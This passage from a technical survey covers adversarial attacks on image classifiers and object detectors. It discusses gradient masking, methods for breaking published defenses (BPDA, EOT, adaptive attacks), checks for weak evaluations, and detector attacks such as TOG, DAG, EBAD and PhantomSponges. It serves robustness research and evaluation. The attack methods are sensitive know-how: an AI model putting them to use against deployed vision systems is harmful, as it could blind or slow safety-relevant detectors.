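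A theorem by Shafahi and coauthors, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, extends this idea to borders of any shape. If the model assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, then an image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial image within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over all possible images. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. For a 300×300 color image, ε = 1 is an average change of about half a grey level per color value.

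Photographs aren't spread evenly among possible images, though. Nearly every possible image is noise, and photographs of one class occupy a tiny part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around each class and writing the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. U must then be at least e^(λn), which is extremely large, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. Even at λ = 0.80, this requires a root-mean-square change of half the pixel range, which is enough to turn any image grey.

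The boxes are probably too small. The seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, so the team flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered them to get the 30,000 needed for the estimate. But the mean squared changes in their attacks were typically around 0.0001 or less, while the theorem requires about 0.25, so a somewhat better estimate wouldn't close the gap.

More pixels did make attacks easier in practice. The same team scaled three image collections to four resolutions and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. For each network, they measured the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts some of their results into root-mean-square grey levels per value:

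| Task and network | 64×64 pixels | 400×400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Food photographs, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Food photographs, most robust network at each size | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Identifying which AI generator made an image, most robust network at each size | 2.2 | 0.45 |

Whether the larger images are "easier" depends on the measure. For the undefended network on food photographs, the total L2 norm rose from 0.41 to 0.91 because the larger images have 39 times as many values. If the L2 distance to the border stayed constant, as in the bright-and-dark example, the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25. With fixed weights and margin, as in the linear example, it would fall by a factor of 39. The change per value in the table falls by factors of 2.4 to 4.8, although it fell by a factor of 11 for an undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task. Resolution clearly affects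 the change per value, but neither simple model predicts the size of the effect correctly.

One likely reason is that more pixels give the attacker finer control. In the linear example, if the signs of the weights are scattered at random and each 2×2 block of values has to move together, as if the image had half the resolution, weights of opposite sign within a block cancel. The average weight available to the attacker falls from 0.04 to 0.015, so the attack needs 2.7 times the change per value, or about 2.5 grey levels instead of 0.94. Zheng and colleagues also found lower-resolution images harder to attack, and they give the similar explanation that the nearest border is farther away when fewer directions are available. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

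### Fragile features that predict the label

A third explanation is that training teaches networks to rely on any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint or strange for a person to use. In 2019, Ilyas and coauthors argued that many of these patterns are non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary images but can be changed by a small perturbation to indicate another class. On this view, an attack changes evidence that is useful for classifying ordinary images.

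Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the central experiment of that work on five sets of medical images:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a target class at random and compute a perturbation of at most 4 grey levels that makes the network answer with that class.
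3. Give the perturbed image the target class as its new label. To a specialist, the resulting dataset looks unchanged but mislabeled.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this dataset alone, then test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

The visible content of the new training images has no relation to their labels, so a network that relied on it would learn nothing useful. Yet the second network, trained on these images, reached a balanced accuracy (which gives every class equal weight) of 59.2% on a set of tissue images, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have done no better than chance, so they must contain patterns that also help classify real, unperturbed images.

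The same study measured how fragile and how useful these patterns are. Under AutoAttack at 4 grey levels, ordinary networks had at most 0.04% accuracy, while adversarially trained networks had between 57% and 74%. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, which fits the idea that networks give up some useful evidence to resist attacks. The experiment doesn't show that non-robust features cause every adversarial error, and it used only 32×32-pixel images.

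*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the weakness in how a network stores its features. Superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart, and at that spacing, moving one unit along any of them changes the reading of each of the others by half a unit. In the networks the paper examines, ordinary images activate a few features that interfere little with one another, while attacked images activate many interfering features. Average interference was about twice as high in non-robust networks as in robust ones.

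That comparison alone can't show whether interference causes the fragility or merely accompanies it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less. The abandoned features had more interference on average than the ones the network kept. In a synthetic dataset with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those features.

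These explanations can all be partly true. A non-robust feature could be a sum of thousands of faint contributions, as in the linear example, and a higher resolution allows more of them. The medical-image experiment is the strongest evidence that the training data play a part, because it shows that the patterns are useful beyond the attacked network. It doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the data rather than the network's design.

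### A measured curve

BlackboxBench shows what part of the curve looked like for attacks published up to 2023. Zheng and colleagues ran a group of black-box attacks on ImageNet images at L∞ budgets from 1 to 32 grey levels. The attackers could see the target model's confidence scores but not its gradients, though some also used a surrogate model. The results are success rates, meaning the share of initially correct images that the attack turned into errors. Converting them into accuracy takes one line:

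accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

With a perturbation budget of 1 grey level, the best attack succeeded 31% of the time, so a model with a clean accuracy of 80% would keep about 55%. With a budget of 32 grey levels, a quarter of what the grey picture requires, every attack but one succeeded 100% of the time, which means an accuracy of 0%.

The true curve must lie at or below these results, and probably far below them at the smallest budgets. Brendel and colleagues had already used gradients to reduce ResNet-50 to 37.0% accuracy at 0.15 of a grey level. Some images were also far harder to attack than others. Zheng and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the space around easy and hard images, and the hard ones appeared to lie farther from the model's decision boundary, as expected from the definition of r(x). These plots are weak evidence, because a two-dimensional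 slice can miss a nearby boundary in another direction.

NES, the only attack that did not cause errors on all the initially correct images at 32 grey levels, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly changed images. It succeeded on 79% of the initially correct images, leaving 21% still classified correctly. The other attacks caused errors on all of these images within the same budget, so the remaining accuracy came from NES's weak search rather than the model's robustness.

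## What it means when an unlimited attack fails

A perfect attack with no size limit fools any model that gives more than one label. If a model keeps some accuracy under a real unlimited attack, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that exist. The attack may be too weak, for instance because it takes too few steps. The other common cause is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial images exist nearby.

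In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found masking in classifiers that tell filled bubbles from empty ones on ballots. They attacked 500 bubbles of each kind with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 255 grey levels, the whole pixel range. That can't be its true robust accuracy, since about half that budget is enough to turn every bubble the same grey. With a different loss function, the same attack reduced accuracy at 255 grey levels to 0%.

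### A gradient of exactly zero

The cause was rounding. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. For one picture of a filled bubble, the logits were 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty". The probability of "empty" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to 0.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this by further factors to get the pixel gradient, so every entry of that gradient is also zero. PGD then moves each pixel value by α · sign(0) = 0, however large the budget. A similar bubble with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a wrong-class probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which was enough to produce a nonzero gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's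 sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one.

The replacement loss is the gap between the two logits. Its gradients with respect to the logits are always −1 and +1, however confident the network is. The table shows accuracy under both losses for three networks, two of which were also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Budget (grey levels) | ResNet-20, clear marks: cross-entropy / logit gap | ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | VGG-16, with ambiguous marks |
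|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% / 100% | 16.8% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 16 | 100% / 99.5% | 64.7% / 0% | 49.2% / 49.5% |
| 64 | 100% / 50.0% | 64.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 255 | 100% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% | 45.3% / 0% |

The second ResNet-20 seems to get more robust as the budget grows, which is impossible. For VGG-16, however, the two losses give nearly the same results up to 64 grey levels and diverge only at 255. A failed unlimited attack is a reason to distrust the search, but it doesn't show that every result at a smaller budget is wrong.

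Nobody had tried to defend these networks. Most known cases of masking come from defenses, some of which break the gradient on purpose.

### How defenses break the search

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, without exceeding the budgets that the defenses were claimed to withstand. The paper also identified three ways a defense can mask its gradients.

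Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step in the model has no useful derivative. For example, the toy classifier with the score s = 3a + 4b − 2.5 could round both pixel values to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The image (0.5, 0.5) would still score 1 and (0.3, 0.3) would still score −0.4, so an adversarial image would still exist at an L∞ distance of 0.2. But a tiny change to a or b would no longer change the score, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would never leave its starting point.

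The attacker can fix this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. In the toy example, this restores the gradient (3, 4), and the attack works again. One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 was 50% under its inventors' attack and 0% under BPDA.

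Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices each time they run. Each gradient reflects only one run's choices, so successive attack steps may work against each other. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs before each step. A defense that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs kept 32.8% accuracy under its inventors' strongest attack, but 0% under an attack using EOT.

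Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations before classifying. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per stage. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and if each doubles it, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Rounding errors can then determine which way the search moves, or the search may stall. The attacker can get around the chain with BPDA or by rewriting the problem in terms of a variable that doesn't need it. Such an attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

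### Checks that expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masking, and Carlini and colleagues turn them into tests for anyone evaluating a defense:

- The success rate should rise with the budget and never fall.
- With a large enough budget, it should reach 100%.
- Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. If they don't, the search is probably stuck on a local peak.
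- White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, shouldn't find adversarial images that the gradient missed.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some have taken a million. They also advise comparing attacks image by image, because similar averages can hide images that only the weaker attack fools.

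Accuracy can stay flat as the budget grows even when the attack is working. One of the ballot classifiers, a linear model with little or no masking, stayed at about 50% from 4 to 32 grey levels under both losses, because the attack had already flipped all the empty bubbles and the filled ones needed a much larger change. But if accuracy on the same images rises with the budget, the attack must have fallen short at the larger budget.

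The 100% check can cast doubt on a defense before anyone attacks it. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, picked a newly published defense partly because it was "obviously insecure". Its inventors had reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. To be that robust, the model would have to classify pictures by their edges. The defense depended on a secret transformation of the image, which Carlini recovered by querying the model, and its claimed robustness of 98% fell to 8%. (GPT-4 wrote all the attack code.)

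Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Most of the checks compare one attack with another, and several weak attacks can easily rank in the expected order. The 100% check is easier to pass because an unlimited search can find a huge number of images that the model gets wrong. An attack that passes it may still miss the few adversarial images within 8 grey levels. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defenses would pass all of it. They put more weight on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works.

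### A front end that hid the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced an extreme case of gradient masking from ordinary parts. They froze a trained classifier and put a small denoising network in front of it. They trained this front end on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changed the image, was fully differentiable, and had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow.

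These are the results for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8 grey levels:

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| Standard PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | not run | 75% |
| Square, a black-box attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with BPDA | not needed | 0% |

The modified attack in the last row computes the gradient of the classifier without the front end. This works because the front end returns nearly the same image that it receives. The resulting perturbation fools the complete model every time, so all the apparent robustness came from the front end's effect on the gradient.

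Two of the checks would have revealed this. The black-box attack, Square, did far better than PGD, and models with the front end kept some accuracy even at an L∞ budget of 1, the whole pixel range. The black-box check became much less useful once the team combined three such models and picked one at random for each prediction. Accuracy was then 74% under Square but 3% under BPDA.

The most misleading result came from a random ensemble whose classifiers had first been adversarially trained at 2 grey levels. Accuracy was 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 90.8% once Square was added. That small difference gave little sign of a problem, but perturbations computed without the front end reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

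Boytsov and colleagues don't fully explain why such a conventional network masks gradients so strongly. They checked for numerical faults like the one in the ballot classifiers and found none.

### A defense that seemed to pass the unlimited test

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them using several layers of one network, and combines the results with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and takes each class's third-highest score across the layers, so one fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

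The inventors had an unusually persuasive argument that the gradients were not masked. When they started from a blank image and ran an unbounded attack towards "cat", the result had cat-like features, so the gradients were clearly guiding the attack in a sensible direction.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking anyway. Plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, mostly because of the model's randomness. They also retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial image nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the retrained model. The attack found the adversarial image only 60% of the time.

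They then built a stronger attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
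| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The corrected accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 11%, down from the 62% that Zhang and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on a model trained from the released code. The 72% figure came from a version that the inventors hadn't released. That version's accuracy might be somewhat higher than 11%, because the inventors' best results used larger models and adversarial training.

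The attack was also corrected. The first version of the re-evaluation ran several stages in a row and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a perturbation could reach k × 8 grey levels, and some were ten times too large. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and having a separate program compare them with the originals to catch any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

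### Indicators of attack failure

Comparing final scores shows that something went wrong but often not what. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside the search instead. They define six automatic tests, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
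| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial image but returned a later one that isn't adversarial | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attacked image fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the whole defense |
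| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They applied the tests to seven published defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. One defense had kept 48% accuracy because the original attack ran for only 10 steps, and its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack ran for 100. No indicator triggered for an adversarially trained model, and its accuracy stayed at 48%.

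The unconstrained attack test flagged five of the seven original evaluations. It missed the evaluations of two defenses, one based on JPEG compression and the other on random image transformations, although the repaired attacks reduced both defenses to almost no accuracy. So the success of an unlimited attack is poor evidence that the same attack is adequate within a budget. Pintor and colleagues similarly note that all six tests detect known failures, and that a stronger attack may still exist when none of them triggers.

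Automated testing cannot yet fully replace a person who studies the defense. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with automated robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems. Masking can also depend on the budget, as it did for VGG-16. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. Against one of them, attacks using the true gradient were the best or close to it, but at 16 grey levels a substitute gradient sometimes worked better.

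Recent papers still cite passed checks as evidence that a defense is sound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that PGD did more damage with 100 steps than with 20, as expected when there is no gradient masking. But extra steps also made attacks more effective against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where masking was severe.

The same checks work for object detectors. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies them to the detector EMS-YOLO and argues that gradient masking is not the cause of its results, because white-box attacks had a large effect while transferred perturbations had almost none. White-box attacks should be stronger when gradients are not masked, but transferred perturbations may also fail because the surrogate model used to create them was poor. The paper leaves a full adaptive evaluation and black-box attacks that query the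 detector to future work.

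## How a perturbation brings a detector's score down

A detector returns a list of labeled boxes, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier, which can only get the label wrong. A perturbation can remove objects from the list, add boxes where there is no object, change the labels, or move the boxes off their objects. These failures lower mAP by very different amounts, and some attacks achieve their goal while hardly affecting mAP.

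### Four dogs and one score

Suppose a test set contains four dogs and nothing else, and a detector finds all four with no false boxes. Precision is 1 at every level of recall, so AP is 1. An attack could then have these effects:

| Effect of the attack | AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Three of the four boxes vanish | 0.25 |
| Twelve false "dog" boxes appear, ranked above the true ones | 0.25 |
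| Twelve false "dog" boxes appear, ranked below the true ones | 1 |
| All four labels change to "cat" | 0 |
| All four boxes shift until their IoU is below 0.5 | 0 |

When three of the four boxes vanish, the remaining one is still correct, so precision stays at 1. But recall and the area under the precision-recall curve cannot exceed 0.25.

Twelve confident false boxes do the same damage without hiding any dogs. The four true boxes then rank 13th to 16th, and precision at each is 1/13, 2/14, 3/15 and 4/16. The usual method applies the highest of these, 4/16, to every recall level, so AP is 0.25. (A plain average would be about 0.17.) If the false boxes rank below the dogs, recall reaches 1 before the first false box, so even a thousand of them wouldn't lower AP.

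False boxes can also keep true ones out of the detector's output. SSD returns at most 200 boxes per image, so if 200 false boxes rank above every true box, it returns no true boxes.

Changing every label to "cat" leaves no dog detections. If the test set also contained cats, the four boxes would count as false cat detections, so the change can lower the scores for both classes.

A box shifted too far also counts as two errors, because the detector misses the dog and adds a false box. If a box shifts sideways by a share s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A shift of 40% gives 0.43, which fails at a threshold of 0.5. A shift of 10% gives 0.82, which passes at that threshold but at only seven of COCO's ten. AP would therefore stay at 1 under the Pascal VOC rule and fall to 0.7 on the COCO average.

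### Loss terms and failures

Each type of failure corresponds to a part of the training loss. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker can make objects vanish by lowering the objectness of candidate boxes, add false detections by raising it, and change a label by minimizing the loss for a wrong class. Raising the localization loss moves the boxes. An attacker who isn't seeking a particular failure can raise the whole loss.

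Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, build three attacks from the training loss of the detector YOLOv3:

L = L_obj + λ₁ · L_noobj + λ₂ · L_loc + L_prob

L_obj penalizes low objectness in boxes that should contain an object, and L_noobj penalizes high objectness in boxes that should be empty. L_loc measures errors in position and size, L_prob measures errors in class, and the two λs are weights. TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) replaces the list of true objects with one the attacker chooses, and uses projected gradient descent to change the image within an L∞ budget of about 8 grey levels.

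For the vanishing attack, the list is empty. L_obj, L_loc and L_prob are sums over boxes that should contain an object, so all three drop out. What remains, up to a constant, is

−Σ ln(1 − C)

where C is the objectness of each candidate box. A box with an objectness of 0.99 adds 4.6 to this sum, and one with 0.01 adds only 0.01. Lowering the sum therefore mostly means suppressing the boxes that the detector is sure of.

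For the mislabelling attack, the list is the detector's own output with wrong labels, so lowering L keeps the boxes where they are and changes only their classes. For the wrong label, Chow and colleagues use either the class the detector scored second highest or the one it scored lowest.

The fabrication attack uses the detector's own output unchanged but raises L instead of lowering it. Raising L also suppresses the real boxes, since it lowers objectness where there is an object. The false boxes probably dominate because nearly all candidates are empty, so raising L_noobj increases objectness almost everywhere in the image.

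All three attacks cut YOLOv3's mAP on Pascal VOC from 83 to below 5. Chow and colleagues point out that vanishing mainly lowers recall, while fabrication and mislabelling lower precision. A follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), adds an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the detector's output is wrong in any way.

A perturbation can lower the score in a different way when it is transferred to another detector. In one example, Chow and colleagues computed a mislabelling perturbation on the 300×300 version of SSD and gave the perturbed image to the 512×512 version, which detected false objects instead of assigning wrong labels. An attack's name therefore describes its effect on the model it was computed for, and its effect on other models may differ.

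### Dense Adversary Generation

One of the earliest attacks on detectors went for the labels. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treat detection as a large number of classification problems, one per proposed region, and try to get them all wrong together. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, attacks the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN as follows:

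1. Collect the regions that the detector's first stage proposes, with a looser filter for duplicates. Raising the filter's IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image.
2. Keep those that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1. These are the targets.
3. Assign a wrong class to each class at random. In one image, for example, every target on a dog might get "boat".
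4. Find the targets that the detector still classifies correctly.
5. For those targets only, compute the gradient that raises the logit of the assigned class and lowers the logit of the correct one, and add the gradients up.
6. Scale the total so that its largest entry is half a grey level, and add it to the image.
7. Go back to step 4. Stop when no target is still correct, or after 150 rounds.

Without step 4, the search could keep widening the gap between two logits for predictions that are already wrong, because that gap has no upper limit. Step 7 accepts any wrong class, not just the one assigned in step 3.

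Perturbing the image also changes which regions the detector's first stage proposes, and the detector may classify the new regions correctly. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem. Attacking a large number of proposals addresses it, because with 3,000 proposals, most plausible new boxes lie within a few pixels of one the attack has already targeted. Xie and colleagues found that mAP fell further as the proposals became denser.

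DAG has no projection step and no fixed norm limit. It only clips the finished image to the range from 0 to 255. Its limit of 150 rounds still caps the change to any value at 75 grey levels, because each round moves a value by at most half a grey level. The search usually stops much sooner. It took an average of 47 rounds on one version of Faster R-CNN and 41 on another, enough to move a value by at most about 24 and 21 grey levels. The actual root-mean-square changes were about 0.35 and 0.22 of a grey level per value.

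DAG therefore has the objective of an unconstrained attack, but its results look more like those of a minimum-distance attack. Its perturbations are small because it takes small steps and stops early, not because it searches for the smallest perturbation. The same is true of the attack on vision-language models by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of the finished perturbations, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern. The shuffled versions lowered mAP by less than half a point.

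### Attacks on a single object

Later mislabelling attacks are often narrower. The attacker picks one object in each image, called the victim, and tries to make the detector give it a particular label, without access to the detector's parameters.

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents CAA, an attack that exploits the fact that some objects tend to appear together. To make a detector label a bird as a table, CAA may also make it label a second bird as a chair, or detect a chair that isn't there. It chooses these helper objects using statistics on how often classes appear in the same image, and bases the size and position of added ones on typical sizes and distances. It starts with no helpers, computes the perturbation on two surrogate detectors and tests it on the target detector. If the attack fails, it adds a helper and tries again,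 up to five times.

The context seems to matter less than the name suggests. With a stated limit of 10 grey levels on Pascal VOC images, attacks without helpers succeeded on average 17.6% of the time across six black-box detectors. Helpers with random labels and positions raised this to 26.7%, and helpers chosen from the statistics raised it to 29.2%. Most of the gain came from having helpers at all, and part of it may come from the extra attempts.

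EBAD, the attack in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), still targets a single victim but makes better use of surrogates. Attackers often minimize the sum of several detectors' losses, hoping that a perturbation that fools all of them will also fool an unknown detector. But detectors compute their losses differently, and YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so Faster R-CNN has almost no effect on the search when the losses are simply added.

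EBAD weights each detector's loss by the average loss divided by that detector's own loss. If two detectors have losses of 60 and 1, the average is 30.5, the weights are 0.51 and 30.5, and each detector contributes 30.5 to the sum. At a budget of 10 grey levels, this weighting raised the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1%, while the rate on YOLOv3 fell from 91.5% to 85.7%.

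The attack then tunes the weights to the target. It nudges one weight up or down, recomputes the perturbation, sends the perturbed image to the target and keeps the value that gives the lowest loss there. On RetinaNet, a detector outside the surrogate set, balancing alone raised the success rate from 11.6% to 30.9%, and tuning with up to five queries raised it to 53.2%. The tuning requires the target's loss value, so Winter and colleagues class EBAD as a grey-box attack.

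### Attacks without a chosen failure

An attack that only wants the output to be wrong can leave the type of error open. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, raise the sum of the classification, localization and confidence losses, but only change pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently predicts:

x′ ← x′ + λ · ∇L · M

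M is a mask that is zero outside the boxes, and the attack recomputes it at every step. Unlike PGD's update, this one uses the gradient's values and not just its signs, so pixels with more influence change more. Where two boxes overlap, M counts both, so the pixels there change twice as much.

The search stops when no boxes are left or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The attacker can also set a target success rate or a limit on distortion, defined as 1 minus the correlation between the original and attacked images. This limit is a kind of budget, but the distortion it measures is not a norm. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a uniformly faded copy of a photograph would have a distortion of 0. Overlapping objects were harder to hide. The attack removed all detections after 90 steps in an image with separate objects, but took about 580 steps in one with an orange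 inside a person's bounding box.

OSFD, introduced by Ding, Chen and colleagues in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, attacks the detector's backbone without using the detector's output. The backbone extracts features from the image, and later parts of the network turn them into boxes. Detectors differ greatly in those later parts, but many have similar or identical backbones, so damage to the features is more likely to transfer to other detectors.

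The attack maximizes the average of

(F(T(x′)) − k · F(x))²

over the features at each stage of the backbone. F(x) is a feature of the original image, k is a constant of at least 1, and T is a random rotation or resizing followed by a blur. Suppose that k is 3 and that a feature has the value 10 where there is an object. The formula compares it with 30, and the gap grows if the feature falls, so the attack suppresses it. Beside the object, T may move a weak feature with a value of 2 to a spot where the original value is about 0. That gap grows if the feature rises, so the attack amplifies it. The object fades while its surroundings light up, and the detector loses true boxes and gains false ones nearby.

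Both k and T help the search get started. With k = 1 and no T, the formula and its gradient would equal 0 at the original image.

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presents AFOG, an attack that also uses feature losses but was designed for transformer-based detectors. While computing the perturbation, AFOG learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable and concentrates the changes there.

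### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

Because non-maximum suppression keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, an attacker can move a detection without changing the coordinates of any box. Suppose that a detector has two candidates for the same dog:

| Candidate | IoU with the dog | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

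The two boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.54, above SSD's limit of 0.45, so SSD keeps only one. Before the attack it keeps A, which counts as correct, but afterwards it keeps B, which is too far off to count. As Winter and colleagues describe it, ShiftAttack causes this by raising the confidence of badly placed boxes until they replace good ones. Daedalus, another attack on this step, shrinks the boxes so that they no longer overlap, and the detector returns a dense mass of false objects.

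PhantomSponges uses similar means to slow the detector down. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, compute a single perturbation that works on any image, by projected gradient descent with an L2 budget. The loss has three parts:

- The first part raises the confidence of candidates below the detector's threshold of 0.25, so that more of them reach non-maximum suppression.
- The second shrinks the boxes, so that fewer of them overlap and get deleted.
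- The third keeps the original detections in place, so that the attack is harder to notice.

If no boxes overlap, the loop has to compare every box with every other one. For n boxes, this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows roughly with the square of n, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues state. On driving scenes, the strongest setting raised the number of boxes entering the loop from 80 to 19,200, and the maximum number of comparisons from about 3,200 to 184 million. The time to process a video frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds.

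The first and third parts conflict, and their weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.6 on the first part and a smaller budget, 9,000 boxes entered the loop and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. It found 18% at the strongest setting, which puts all the weight on the first part.

Winter and colleagues used that strongest setting in their benchmark but found only a small effect on the detectors' scores. They attributed this to the attack's aim of preserving the original detections, but that can't be the reason, because the part of the loss that preserves them had a weight of zero. At the same setting, Shapira and colleagues reported that only 3.7% of the original objects in Pascal VOC images were still detected. Differences in how the two teams applied the perturbation, or in the confidence a box needed to count, seem more likely explanations.

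Detectors such as DETR have no non-maximum suppression, so there is no such step for these attacks to exploit.

### Successful attacks that mAP misses

The PhantomSponges attack makes a detector take more than twice as long per frame, but it may barely lower mAP. Raising a phantom box's confidence above 0.25 does not improve the attack's loss, so most phantom boxes should rank below the real objects. Thousands of them may therefore have almost no effect on AP, like the twelve low-ranked boxes in the dog example.

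When an attack targets a single object, the other objects dilute its effect on the score. If an image contains six objects of one class and the attack changes the label of one, recall can still reach 5/6, and AP may be as high as 0.83. Cai, Xie and colleagues chose not to use mAP because it takes all the objects into account and their attack targets only one.

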